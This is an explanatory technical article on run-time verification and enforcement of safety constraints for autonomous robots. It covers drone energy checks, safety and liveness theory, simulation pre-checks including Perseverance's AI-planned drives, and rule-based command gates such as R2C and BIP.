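# Run-time verification of robot controllers: keeping an autonomous robot within safety limits its planner did not know

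## Why a sound plan can become unsafe, and what a run-time check does

Run-time verification means checking a system against stated limits while it is working. Autonomous robots need it because a program, the planner, chooses their plans before anyone knows exactly what conditions they will meet. A *plan* is a sequence of actions or waypoints worked out from a model of the robot and its surroundings. If the wind later picks up or somebody shuts a door, a plan that was sound when the planner produced it can become unsafe, even if nobody made a mistake.

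*Safety constraints* are conditions that the robot must never break during execution, such as always keeping enough energy to return. A *monitor* is a program that reads the execution as it happens and reports whether a constraint holds. A monitor that can also block, change or replace a command before the robot breaks the constraint performs *run-time enforcement*. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, describe run-time verification as a lightweight but rigorous complement to exhaustive proof. It works on a *trace*, the recorded sequence of states and events of one execution, so it gives precise information about that execution only. Engineers can study a trace offline, after the execution, or online, during it, but only online checks can keep the robot from breaking a constraint.

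### The layers of a robot's software

Most robot software is layered. In *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues describe the three levels used at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. The decisional level at the top produces the task plan and supervises its execution. The functional level at the bottom contains the robot's basic functions (image processing, obstacle avoidance, motion control), each in a module that offers services to the rest. The execution control level between them applies safety rules to the requests going down and keeps the modules from interacting in ways that could be catastrophic. This middle level is a *command gate*, a component that accepts or refuses each request from the planner to the basic functions.

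*A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots* (Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues, 2024) describes a layered system in which the planner handles "pass through the door" as one action. The middle layer expands this into checking the door, opening it if necessary, going through and closing it again. The lowest layer does the sensing, steering and motor control. The *controller* is the software that turns a plan or goal into commands to motors and instruments. Depending on the design, it may sit in the middle layer, the lowest layer, or both.

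Each higher layer works with less detail over a longer period. The bottom layer represents the robot's position and heading as continuous numbers, while the planner represents only facts such as "robot r is at location l". The omission is deliberate, because including every motor command would make the planner's search far too large. But if a safety limit depends on the omitted detail, the planner cannot ensure that its plan stays within that limit.

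### Why plans leave constraints out

Often nobody knows the relevant number when the plan is made. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) gives the example of a traveller going from Trento to Canberra, who books the long flight in advance but cannot decide from home where to eat in Milan airport or what to do if a delay in Hong Kong means missing the last connection. The plan has gaps because the traveller's model of the journey is incomplete. Similarly, a drone operator cannot know in advance what the wind will be at a particular mast at a particular minute.

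Sometimes the number is available but takes too much work to include. Planners commonly describe an action by its preconditions and effects, and Ghallab and colleagues judge such descriptions "often too abstract to be of great use to actors". They also say that plans will stay partial as long as avoiding possible mistakes isn't worth the modelling, information gathering and thorough planning required. That is plainly right for lunch in Milan, but a mistake by a drone above houses is serious, so the rule seems to justify more modelling. Yet no practical amount of modelling on the ground can predict the wind an hour ahead. It takes less work to leave the constraint out of the plan and test it later, provided that somebody does test it.

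A sound plan can also become unsafe for an organisational reason. According to Bensalem and colleagues, different programmers write the components of a robot, and most of them know little about the other components. The laboratory's most complex experiments run on half a million to a million lines of code. They say no current architecture can unambiguously answer certain questions, such as whether the robot's speed is consistent with the range of its sensor and the time it takes to process the data. Different teams are responsible for the speed and the sensor, and the person who wrote the planner's model may not know that the sensor's range and processing time limit the safe speed.

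The planner itself may also be wrong. *Fault tolerant planning* deals with faults that remain in a planner's models and search rules after development. Its design uses four complementary mechanisms to detect planning errors, then recovers by using redundant planning models that differ from one another. The researchers injected faults into the models, ran the real robot software on simulated hardware, and found that the design greatly improved reliability without significantly reducing performance. The models must differ because a check derived from the same faulty model as the plan will pass the faulty plan.

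### A drone with 60 Wh left

Suppose a drone has 60 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in its battery. It must fly 2 km to a mast, inspect it, and fly back. The inspection uses 8 Wh, and the drone must land with a *reserve* of 10 Wh, which is energy that must remain unused at the end of the task. The planner uses a figure of 8 Wh per kilometre in both directions. The task then needs 40 Wh, or 50 Wh with the reserve, so the plan passes with 10 Wh to spare.

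On the day of the flight, a wind blows from the drone's base towards the mast. The drone uses only 7 Wh per kilometre flying out with the wind behind it, but will use 15 Wh per kilometre flying back against it.

| Energy in Wh | As planned | In the real wind |
|---|---|---|
| Flight out | 16 | 14 |
| Left on arrival at the mast | 44 | 46 |
| Inspection | 8 | 8 |
| Flight back | 16 | 30 |
| Reserve | 10 | 10 |
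| Needed from the mast onwards | 34 | 48 |

The drone arrives with 46 Wh, 2 more than planned, but needs 48 to continue without breaking the constraint. If it carries on, it breaks the constraint and lands with 8 Wh.

Several reasonable-looking checks miss this. The battery holds 46 Wh, which is above the planned level of 44 Wh and well above the 34 Wh still needed at the planned rate, so both comparisons pass. Using the consumption that the drone measured on the way out is worse, because at 7 Wh per kilometre the estimated remaining need drops to 32 Wh. Whatever lowered consumption on the outward leg raises it on the return leg, so the lower the measured consumption, the more misleading this check becomes.

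A correct check needs both a current battery reading and an estimate of the energy the return flight will use in the current wind. Here, 46 Wh is available but going ahead with the inspection would require 48 Wh, so the check rejects the inspection and sends the drone home, where it lands with 16 Wh. The check would have allowed the inspection if the return flight used no more than 14 Wh per kilometre.

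The same problem exists in real planning software. The system of Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues tests an action's preconditions before starting it, but it does so against a knowledge base, a store of beliefs about the world. The software updates these beliefs partly by assuming that each finished action had its intended effects. When the beliefs no longer match the world, the test checks the plan against the plan's own predictions.

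### Safety and liveness

Whether a monitor can check a requirement depends on the requirement's logical form. Alpern and Schneider (1985) give the standard account in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops is taken to repeat its last state forever) and a property as the set of acceptable sequences.

A *safety property* rules out some "bad thing". Formally, $P$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$, there is a point $i$ such that no continuation $\beta$ of the first $i$ states gets back into $P$:

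$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Every violation of a safety property shows up within a finite stretch of execution, and nothing that happens later can undo it. One such property is "the battery never falls below 10 Wh before landing". If the drone is still in the air with 9.9 Wh, the flight has violated the property, even if the drone then lands safely.

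A *liveness property* requires that some "good thing" happens eventually. Here the condition is that every finite stretch $\alpha$ still has some acceptable continuation:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

For example, a monitor reading the trace can never declare the requirement "the drone eventually inspects the mast" broken, because the inspection might still come even after an hour of hovering. In practice the battery will be flat by then, but the definition covers all sequences of states, including physically impossible ones.

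Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "Inspect the mast and come home with the reserve intact", keeping the reserve intact is the safety part, and inspecting the mast and coming home is the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the overlap of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar P$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ be everything except the executions that lie in $\bar P$ but outside $P$. The overlap of $\bar P$ and $L$ is then $P$. To see that $L$ is a liveness property, suppose some finite beginning of an execution had no continuation in $L$. All its continuations would then lie in $\bar P$ but outside $P$, so removing them from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains $P$, which contradicts the choice of $\bar P$.

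A monitor can therefore detect violations of the safety part, because each one occurs within a finite stretch of the trace, and the monitor will reach the end of that stretch. The usual way to handle the liveness part is to add a deadline. "Inspect the mast within 20 minutes" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect the violation once 20 minutes have passed without an inspection.

All of this assumes that the trace is accurate. Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues mention a robot that drops a workpiece while loading a machine, does not detect this because its sensing is limited, and reports success. The fault becomes apparent only when the next processing step fails.

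### From detection to enforcement

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. The mechanism cannot see future steps, so it cannot allow a bad beginning on the grounds that the execution might end well, and it must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps.

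The run-time check can use a *security automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton receives each step before the program takes it. If the automaton has a move for that step, it makes the move and the program proceeds; otherwise, the program stops. Schneider's example forbids sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no move for a send. A robot version might forbid driving while the arm is unfolded. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. The automaton gives protection only if the program cannot tamper with it and it receives every relevant step. For example, a rule about driving gives little protection if it covers the planner's drive command but the obstacle-avoidance module can also turn the wheels.

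The converse of Schneider's result is false, because some safety properties cannot be enforced. His own example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A mechanism can detect a violation but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues developed this point into a general theory by distinguishing events a mechanism can control from those it can only observe. For example, a mechanism can enforce a rule that bars logins for three time units after a failure, because it can control logins. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow every request within three time units, because a tick of the clock breaks that rule.

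Battery charge, like the time available, only runs down during flight. Suppose the drone inspects the mast after all, and a monitor raises an alarm when the battery falls below 10 Wh. The drone leaves the mast with 38 Wh, and the alarm comes about 130 metres from home, too late to keep the reserve intact. Returning with the full reserve takes 40 Wh, and if the inspection draws power evenly, the battery falls to that level three-quarters of the way through the inspection. This is the *point of no return*, the last moment at which a safe fallback is still possible. A *fallback* is the trusted behaviour that takes over after an intervention, here the flight home.

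To prevent the violation, the engineer has to replace the original rule with a stricter one about something the robot can control. Under the new rule, the robot may start a step only if the battery will still cover the return flight and the reserve afterwards. Only the command to inspect could break this rule, and the robot can refuse that command. As Schneider noted, a mechanism that enforces a stronger rule also enforces the weaker one, but it may forbid harmless executions. If the wind had dropped during the inspection and the return had used 12 Wh per kilometre, the remainder of the mission would have needed 42 Wh, and the refusal would have been a *false alarm*, an intervention where the original action would have been safe.

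The stricter rule depends on a prediction. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) criticises older enforcement work for mechanisms that step in only once the trace would start to violate the rule, which may be too late for a physical system. The mechanism has to look ahead over a span whose length may be unknown. For the drone at the mast, that span is the entire flight home. The mechanism also has to decide immediately, because it cannot pause the environment while it computes.

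A run-time check also depends on having a safe fallback. A program can nearly always be halted, but stopping a drone's motors at 100 metres is not safe. In an accident on 19 November 2020, examined by the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, a police drone had a return-to-home function but could not fly back against the wind. The wind at 400 feet exceeded the forecast, the manufacturer's limit and the drone's own top speed, which was lower than usual because one of its two batteries had disconnected shortly after takeoff. By the pilot's account in the AAIB bulletin, the return-to-home function appeared to activate, but the drone came no closer. It drifted out of sight, lost contact, began an automatic landing when the battery ran low, hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a balcony. A larger energy reserve would not have helped, because the drone was slower than the wind. A useful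 check would have compared its achievable airspeed with the wind speed before it needed to fly back.

Commercial autopilots already include predictive checks. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for the widely used PX4 autopilot, describes a simple failsafe based on battery level and a second that compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to return, including climb, descent, landing and a safety margin. The second therefore triggers earlier when the drone is far from home. *Failsafe scenarios*, from the drone maker Wingtra, describes a similar calculation that also includes wind speed and direction, the factors that decide the case at the mast. In both products, the comparison can be used for detection or enforcement. With some settings, PX4 only displays a warning, and Wingtra's assisted mode shows a message that the operator has to act on.

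### Proof, simulation and live check

Engineers can test a constraint at three times. A *design-time proof* comes before the robot goes into service and covers every execution that the model allows. Schneider points out that a program with such a proof needs no run-time check. Researchers favour this route. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers, of which 130 used model checking, an automated search through all the states of a model, and 24 used run-time verification. The use of run-time verification has grown substantially since 2013. However, Caldas and colleagues consider design-time guarantees impractical or even impossible for robots in uncertain surroundings.

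A *simulated pre-check* runs one plan in a model before the real robot carries it out. Bensalem and colleagues stress that each run covers a single set of conditions, and Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct. The result depends heavily on what goes into the model. A simulation using the planned 8 Wh per kilometre passes the drone's task, at 50 Wh out of 60. If the simulation included the real wind, the total would be 62 Wh and the drone would stay on the ground.

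A *live check* tests the constraint on current measurements, just before or during an action. At the mast, it uses the actual wind and battery level, but by then the drone has used 14 Wh getting there and will need another 30 Wh to return without having done the inspection.

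## Simulating the plan before the robot carries it out

A simulated pre-check covers the whole mission, so it can reject the first step because of what would happen in the last one. A simulation that included the real wind would have prevented the drone's wasted trip to the mast.

The case for checking a plan in advance is even stronger for Mars rovers. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach them. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team running NASA's Perseverance rover typically gets at most one chance per Martian day, or sol, to send commands. The team can't stop the rover in the middle of a mistake, but it has hours to look for mistakes before sending the commands. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports about 60 simulations per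 planning day. Each takes around 20 seconds, or a couple of minutes if the plan covers a three-sol weekend. The rover's drivers see the simulated track drawn over images of the terrain, change the plan and simulate it again. The simulations run on Earth, so they don't use the rover's own processors.

Engineers can also run tests in a simulator that would be too risky on the real rover. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and runs the rover, engineers fed random sequences of commands into their simulator, a technique known as fuzz testing, and found tens of fatal bugs in the rover's flight software. JPL built *ROAMS*, an earlier rover simulator, partly to explore conditions that no physical testbed could reproduce.

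### The AI-planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m at the rim of Jezero Crater, the first drives on another world along routes planned by an AI. The two first-hand accounts are JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

JPL's engineers used Anthropic's Claude models to choose waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Human drivers normally do this by hand. The engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude then analysed orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised the waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers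 had developed for an earlier Mars mission.

JPL then ran the commands through its *digital twin*, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes the same step as a check on the rover's projected positions and hazards along the route.

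Both descriptions fit SSim (Surface Simulation), the simulator that Verma and colleagues describe. JPL does not name the twin it used in December, so the link is an inference, but the drivers use SSim throughout each planning shift. SSim runs the real flight software on a computer on Earth. It takes in the new commands, terrain elevation maps, the positions of the rover's joints, and the rover's stored state, made up of several hundred thousand variables sent back from Mars. It then records the messages the flight software would produce and the positions the rover would pass through.

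The simulation's messages show whether the commands suit the state the rover will be in when it receives them. Townsend and Maimone (2024), in *Remotely Controlled Mobility*, say that the simulation flags mismatches early enough for the drivers to correct them. For example, a self-steered drive normally ends when a time limit raises a fault, and the flight software then refuses further driving commands until something clears the fault. If a plan left out the command to clear it, the next drive would not start. A simulation can reveal the omission in seconds, whereas discovering it on Mars would delay the rover by at least a sol.

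The 500,000 figure is the number of variables in the replica, not the number of situations JPL tried. Even with that many variables, a run can depend on a single guess about how the sand will behave.

Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports that the twin found a fault in the route. The one change Anthropic describes came from the drivers. Images from the rover's ground-level cameras gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and they split the route there more precisely than Claude had. Claude had not received those images, which seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. The drivers' other changes were minor. Human review with better data improved the plan in a way that simulating Claude's version might not have.

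The rover also did much of its own steering. NASA's map of the second drive marks seven waypoints over the 246 m, and a system called AutoNav steers the rover between them. AutoNav photographs the terrain while the rover is moving, builds a 3D map of the hazards and plots a course, as described in JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). The rover has covered more than 90% of its total distance this way. It also carries a planner that makes scheduling decisions on the spot, described in Chien, Francis and Gaines's *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026). JPL's animation *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths the software compared from moment to moment on 10 December. The rover's actual track closely matches the planned one.

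While the rover moves, its flight software checks eight times a second for dozens of possible faults, such as excessive tilt or suspension angle. The drivers adjust the limits for these checks before each drive, based partly on the simulation.

Advance planning also covers hazards that AutoNav cannot detect. AutoNav works from the shape of the ground, and some dangerous ground has a harmless shape. The drivers mark such places as keep-out zones, using orbital images and pictures from the rover. Even with visual correction, the rover's estimate of its position drifts by 1–2% of the distance driven, which can exceed 10 m on the longest drives. The flight software enlarges the zones to match this drift.

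The two successful drives are therefore evidence of how well Claude's waypoints, the simulation, the drivers' corrections, AutoNav and the fault checks worked together. They are much weaker evidence of how safe the waypoints would have been alone.

### Simulating each action on board

A robot working among people cannot rely on a simulation run hours earlier, because the people will have moved. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and their colleagues put the simulator inside the robot's control system, where it simulates each possible next action just before the robot takes one. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call this a *consequence engine*.

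The engine starts from the current positions of the robot and everything moving around it. For each candidate action in turn, it simulates the robot carrying out the action while everything else behaves as its model predicts, then scores the outcome for danger. It passes the scores to the controller, which selects an action. The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can still operate without the engine.

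In the experiments, the engine repeated this loop every half second. The simulator ran at about 600 times real speed, so in that time it could simulate about 300 seconds, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of about 30 actions. The robots, small wheeled machines called e-pucks, lacked the computing power for this, so a laptop ran the simulations and sent the results over WiFi. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version on Nao robots that reduced the computation by sampling only some of the options.

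In the first experiments, a second robot stood in for a human, and only the robot with the engine could detect a virtual hole in the floor. If every action was equally safe for the human, the selection rule picked one that was safe for the robot. Otherwise it picked the action least dangerous for the human. In the worked example, standing still keeps the robot safe but lets the human fall into the hole, which scores 10 for danger. Moving ahead and to the right causes a slow collision, which scores 4 for both the human and the robot, so the rule chooses that action. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) that the software itself scored each action with a weighted sum that also included progress towards the goal.

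The robot avoided the hole in every run when it was alone. When a second robot, standing in for a human, headed for the hole, the first intercepted and diverted it every time. With two stand-ins at equal distances from the hole, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of 33 runs, including both in 9%, and neither in the rest. In the run that Winfield and colleagues describe, the engine detected both dangers but ranked neither rescue above the other, and the robot tried to reach both stand-ins and reached neither in time. The robot succeeded when small differences in starting position and timing made one danger show up first. Good predictions helped little because the engine compared single actions afresh every half second and nothing in it committed the robot to finishing a rescue.

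Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested the idea in a more crowded setting. One robot had to cross a corridor where five others were moving about, and it counted as in danger whenever another robot came within 22 cm. Blum and colleagues compared the consequence engine with a simple controller that drove straight ahead and swerved only at short range. They ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation.

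| Average per run | Real robots | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time in danger, simple controller | 25.2% | 22.3% |
| Time in danger, consequence engine | 2.0% | 0.35% |
| Crossing time, simple controller | 19.6 s | 25.3 s |
| Crossing time, consequence engine | 31.6 s | 35.8 s |

On the real robots, the engine reduced the time in danger by more than 90%, but the crossing took about 60% longer. To save computing, it ignored destinations and other robots outside an area around its own robot, which cut the number of simulations to about nine per cycle.

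Simulating further ahead does not always make the robot safer. Prediction errors grow with time, and over a long enough period almost every action leads to some danger, so a robot that looked ahead without limit would never move. Blum and colleagues let the simulated period vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. The engine lengthened it by half after a safe result and shortened it by a fifth after a dangerous one.

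### What a run of clean simulations proves

Simulations are cheap enough to repeat under many different conditions, which allows a statistical claim about the plan. Suppose a plan fails with probability $p$ each time, and engineers simulate it $N$ times under independently drawn conditions. The chance that every run passes is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

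$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If 300 simulated runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With 3,000 such runs, it is about 0.1%. At 20 seconds per run, 300 runs take 100 minutes on one computer and 3,000 take nearly 17 hours. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, or almost two years on one computer, although many computers can share the work.

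The two AI-planned drives by themselves are little evidence that the method is reliable. The approximation breaks down for so few drives, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate, so a method that fails three times out of four could still have produced this record.

Simulation runs can easily fail to be independent. SSim is deterministic (the same inputs always give the same output), so 300 repeats of one simulation count as one run. The 60 simulations on a planning day don't count as $N = 60 $ either, because the drivers change the plan between runs. If a run fails and the engineers repair the plan, they have to start counting again, since the earlier runs tested a different plan.

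The bound also assumes that conditions occur as often in the simulator as in the real world. Suppose the drone uses 7 to 12 Wh per kilometre on the simulated flight home, but on one day in twenty real wind pushes consumption above 14. The plan passes all 3,000 runs, which gives a bound of 0.1%. The real drone uses some of its reserve on 5% of days, fifty times the bound.

A term for the simulator's own error repairs the formula. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the world assign to any set of traces. Then, with the same 95% confidence,

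$$p_{\text{real}} \le \frac{3}{N} + d$$

More simulation runs reduce the first term but do not change $d$, which covers errors in the simulator's physics and weather. The only way to estimate $d$ is to compare the simulator with real executions.

### The gap between simulator and reality

The corridor experiment allows a comparison between simulated and real robots. With the simple controller, both spent similar shares of their time in danger, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the consequence engine, the real robot's share was about six times the simulated robot's, so the simulator predicted the real robot's time in danger poorly.

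Blum and colleagues explain that this is because, in the all-simulated runs, the same program made the engine's predictions and simulated the world, so there was no reality gap. A check that shares a faulty model with the planner has the same weakness. A controller that relies on a simulator will look too good when engineers test it in that simulator, so they need a different one, or the real robot, to find out how well it will perform.

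The 1.7-percentage-point difference in time in danger also gives a rough minimum for $d$ in this experiment. After about 180 runs, $3/N$ falls below that minimum, and improving the simulator would then strengthen the guarantee more than further runs would.

These conditions were easy because a motion-capture system supplied nearly exact positions and the simulator contained the same control code that the other robots were running. No such code is available for pedestrians. In 10–20% of the fully simulated runs, robots also got stuck on walls or occasionally on each other, which the small irregularities of real motion prevented in the physical experiments. The researchers discarded those runs, but the same defect would have produced false alarms in a pre-check.

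Perseverance's driving record is the closest thing to a measure of the gap between simulation and reality for that rover. Of 163 drives attempted by October 2022, 15 (about 9%) ended in a fault that the planners had not expected, even though simulation was part of daily planning. To simulate a drive accurately, the model mostly has to get the ground right, but an elevation map records only the ground's shape, not how well wheels grip it. Townsend and Maimone list tuning slip models among the jobs that still need an operator's attention.

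JPL narrows the gap by testing driving features on Mars in small, protected steps. At first, the team ran the software that tracks the rover's motion from images but ignored its results. It first tested the mode that stops for obstacles with a lowered height threshold, so that small, harmless rocks counted as hazards. It tested AutoNav on ground without obstacles, then had it steer around a large rock, with the suspension limits set so tightly that the rover would stop if its front wheels began to climb. After each step, as Verma, Hartman and colleagues describe, engineers compared the performance with tests on Earth before releasing the feature for general use. Drivers also make short experimental drives onto a new surface texture before they plan a crossing. After years of this, they have well-understood data for several types of terrain, and simulated drives are most trustworthy on those.

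## Checking every command and event against written rules

Some faults get past simulation, so researchers at LAAS and at Verimag, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble, added a command gate to the robot itself as a further check. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the level above the gate contains mistakes, because that level's programs include procedures written by hand, some of which may be wrong. The gate should therefore refuse any request that would take the robot into a forbidden state. A bug higher up can then still waste time or ruin the mission, but it can't make the basic functions do anything the rules forbid.

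Checking a request is much easier than producing a good plan, because a planner has to search through many possible futures, while the gate only has to check one request and the robot's present state against a list of rules. But the gate enforces only the rules on that list, so it will allow the robot to drive with its arm unfolded if nobody wrote a rule against it.

### The Request and Resource Checker

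Félix Ingrand and Frédéric Py of LAAS introduced their gate, R2C (Request and Resource Checker), in 2002. *Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) describes it as a "safety bag" that allows acceptable states and avoids forbidden ones.

R2C read every request sent to the basic functions and every report they sent back. From these it kept a record of what the robot was doing, including which services were running and which had finished successfully. If a new request would have led to a forbidden state, R2C either rejected the request or stopped a running service. Otherwise it let the request through.

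One rule concerned GoTo, the service that drives the robot to a target. The rule barred GoTo if the robot was relying on its stereo cameras to locate itself but the stereo software wasn't running, or if it was relying on GPS and reception was below 10%. R2C rejected the planner's GoTo request if GPS reception was already too low, and stopped the drive if reception fell too low along the way.

When two services conflict, the engineer has to decide which one takes priority. On LAAS's rover Dala, a request to drive fails if the rover is taking a high-resolution picture, but a request to communicate with the orbiter interrupts a drive. Interrupting the drive seems sensible because the orbiter is only in view at certain times and the drive can resume later.

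The gate's checks also have to be fast. The LAAS software compiled the rules in advance into a structure resembling an *ordered binary decision diagram*, a chart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. For GoTo, the first question could be whether the robot is using stereo. If it is, the next question is whether the stereo software is running, and no further question is needed. If the robot isn't using stereo, the next question is whether it is using GPS and, if so, whether reception is below 10%. No route through this chart has more than three questions. A larger rule set needs a larger chart, but no question appears twice on the same route, so engineers know the longest possible checking time before the robot sets off.

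The drawback is that compiling some sets of rules produces a chart that grows exponentially with the number of facts it covers. The chart's size can also depend heavily on the order of the questions. Py and Ingrand say that engineers can also check the chart offline for temporal properties. In experiments on LAAS's mobile robots, the controller caught design errors in the decision-making components that would have had disastrous consequences.

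### Building the rules into the robot's software

R2C kept its own record of the robot's state, separate from the state inside the modules it controlled, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that the two could differ. If R2C listed a camera as idle while it was still taking a picture, even a correct rule would produce the wrong decision. R2C also worked only on requests and reports, so it couldn't control the individual steps inside a module.

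Its successor used a single model for both jobs. LAAS builds its basic functions with GenoM, a tool that creates each module from a standard template and calls the programmers' own C or C++ code at set points. Another tool translates these modules into BIP (behaviour, interaction, priority), Verimag's framework for modelling systems with many interacting parts. Each part's behaviour is a small state machine. *Connectors* define the steps that several parts can take together and may attach conditions to them. Priorities choose between steps that are possible at the same time.

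Engineers add safety rules to the model as extra connectors. While the robot runs, a program called the BIP engine repeatedly works out which steps are currently possible, chooses one and carries it out. Steps that would break a rule are never among the options. Bensalem and colleagues call the resulting controller "correct by construction" because the engine runs the model that contains the rules. The method covers how the modules work together but doesn't verify the C and C++ code inside them.

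The researchers tested the design on Dala in a mock Mars mission. The rover visited a series of places, photographed the ground there and sent the pictures to a simulated orbiter.

Movement blurs high-resolution pictures, so one rule forbids Dala to drive while taking one. The camera service has a variable that is true while a picture is in progress, and a connector uses it to decide whether driving may start:

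$$\text{driving may start} \iff \neg(\text{picture in progress} \land \text{camera is high-resolution})$$

If the condition fails, a second connector rejects the request and reports the reason to the decisional level. Two more connectors apply the rule in the other direction, to picture requests that arrive while the rover is driving. The low-resolution panoramic camera is exempt.

The checks could still miss a conflict if a request to drive and a request for a picture arrived together, because each could pass its test before the other service had started. Dala's model prevents this with a token that a module must hold while it handles a request. There is only one token, so two modules can't start services at the same moment.

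Another rule stops the rover from driving on old data. The navigation module works out how fast the rover should move and writes this speed reference where the wheel module can read it. According to Bensalem and colleagues, it does so every ten ticks of the robot's clock, or 100 milliseconds. If the navigation module hangs, the wheels could keep following its last instruction towards an obstacle that has since appeared. A counter therefore tracks the age of the speed reference, and once that age exceeds ten ticks, a connector stops the driving service and reports that the data is stale. The rule is enforceable because the robot can stop driving, even though it can't prevent data from ageing.

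Dala also has a rule about power. When a device asks to use the battery, the gate adds the device's demand to the total already in use and rejects the request if the sum is more than the supply can carry. This rule needs only present values, whereas the drone's energy rule also needs a forecast, which some other part of the robot would have to provide.

The researchers injected faults while the real rover was running. The engine blocked the forbidden actions and reported them to the decisional level, which took corrective action.

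The main drawback was the extra computing time. Over five runs of a short mission, the BIP version used about ten times as much processor time as GenoM alone, and processor usage was 52% instead of 6.3%. The mission took about four and a half minutes with either version. BIP was only about four seconds slower, probably because the rover spent so much time on physical actions such as driving. The researchers left out the safety rules to make the comparison fair, so the figures measure the extra load from the engine itself. The engine recalculates all the possible steps on every cycle and runs continuously, even when there is nothing to do. Limiting it to 25 cycles a second halved the processor load.

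### How a safety rule can jam the robot

Every added rule removes some of the robot's options, and a combination of rules can remove all of them. In a *deadlock*, the parts of a system are waiting for one another and none can proceed. A deadlocked robot may comply with every rule about what it must never do, because it isn't doing anything, but it can't finish its mission and may be unable to act on a request to stop.

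Verimag's D-Finder tool searches BIP models for deadlocks. Dala's software has far too many possible states to list, so D-Finder works with conditions that every reachable state must meet. One set, $CI$, comes from the individual components, and another, $II$, comes from the connectors between them. A third condition, $DIS$, picks out the states in which a deadlock can occur. The model is free of deadlocks if no state can meet all three conditions, which means that

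$$CI \land II \land DIS$$

has no solution. The conditions are loose enough to include some states that the robot can never reach, so D-Finder can also report deadlocks that will never happen. In early work on Dala's navigation module, it reported several potential deadlocks, and a further search showed that all of them were unreachable.

Later, D-Finder found a genuine deadlock that a safety rule had caused. Dala's map module builds a map of nearby obstacles, which the navigation module reads. To keep the rover from steering by an old map, engineers added a connector that barred the navigation module from reading a map whose age counter had reached five. D-Finder found that the following could happen:

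1. The map module finishes its work and stops, so the map is no longer updated and its age reaches five.
2. The navigation module's scheduler tries to read the map. The connector bars it, and the scheduler waits.
3. The scheduler's timer can't restart until the scheduler moves on. All the modules' timers advance together, so this one holds up the rest.
4. With its timers stopped, the map module can't run again, so it never produces the fresh map that the scheduler is waiting for.
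5. The navigation module can't handle a new request either, because it is waiting for a running service to end and that service depends on the scheduler.

The engineers first tried adding a connector that would abort GoTo whenever the map was too old. D-Finder found nearly the same deadlock again, because the connector required GoTo to accept an abort instruction, which it can't do if it is already aborting. In the version that worked, the connector aborts GoTo only if it is running, and the scheduler can proceed either way.

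Both the original rule and the first repair look reasonable. Bensalem and colleagues say that removing the shared timing wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the condition on reading the map was too restrictive. Engineers therefore need to check for deadlocks again each time they add or change a rule.

Some deadlocks on Dala had causes other than safety rules. In one, two timers and the components that depended on them were all waiting for one another. In another, the antenna module took a lock and never released it.

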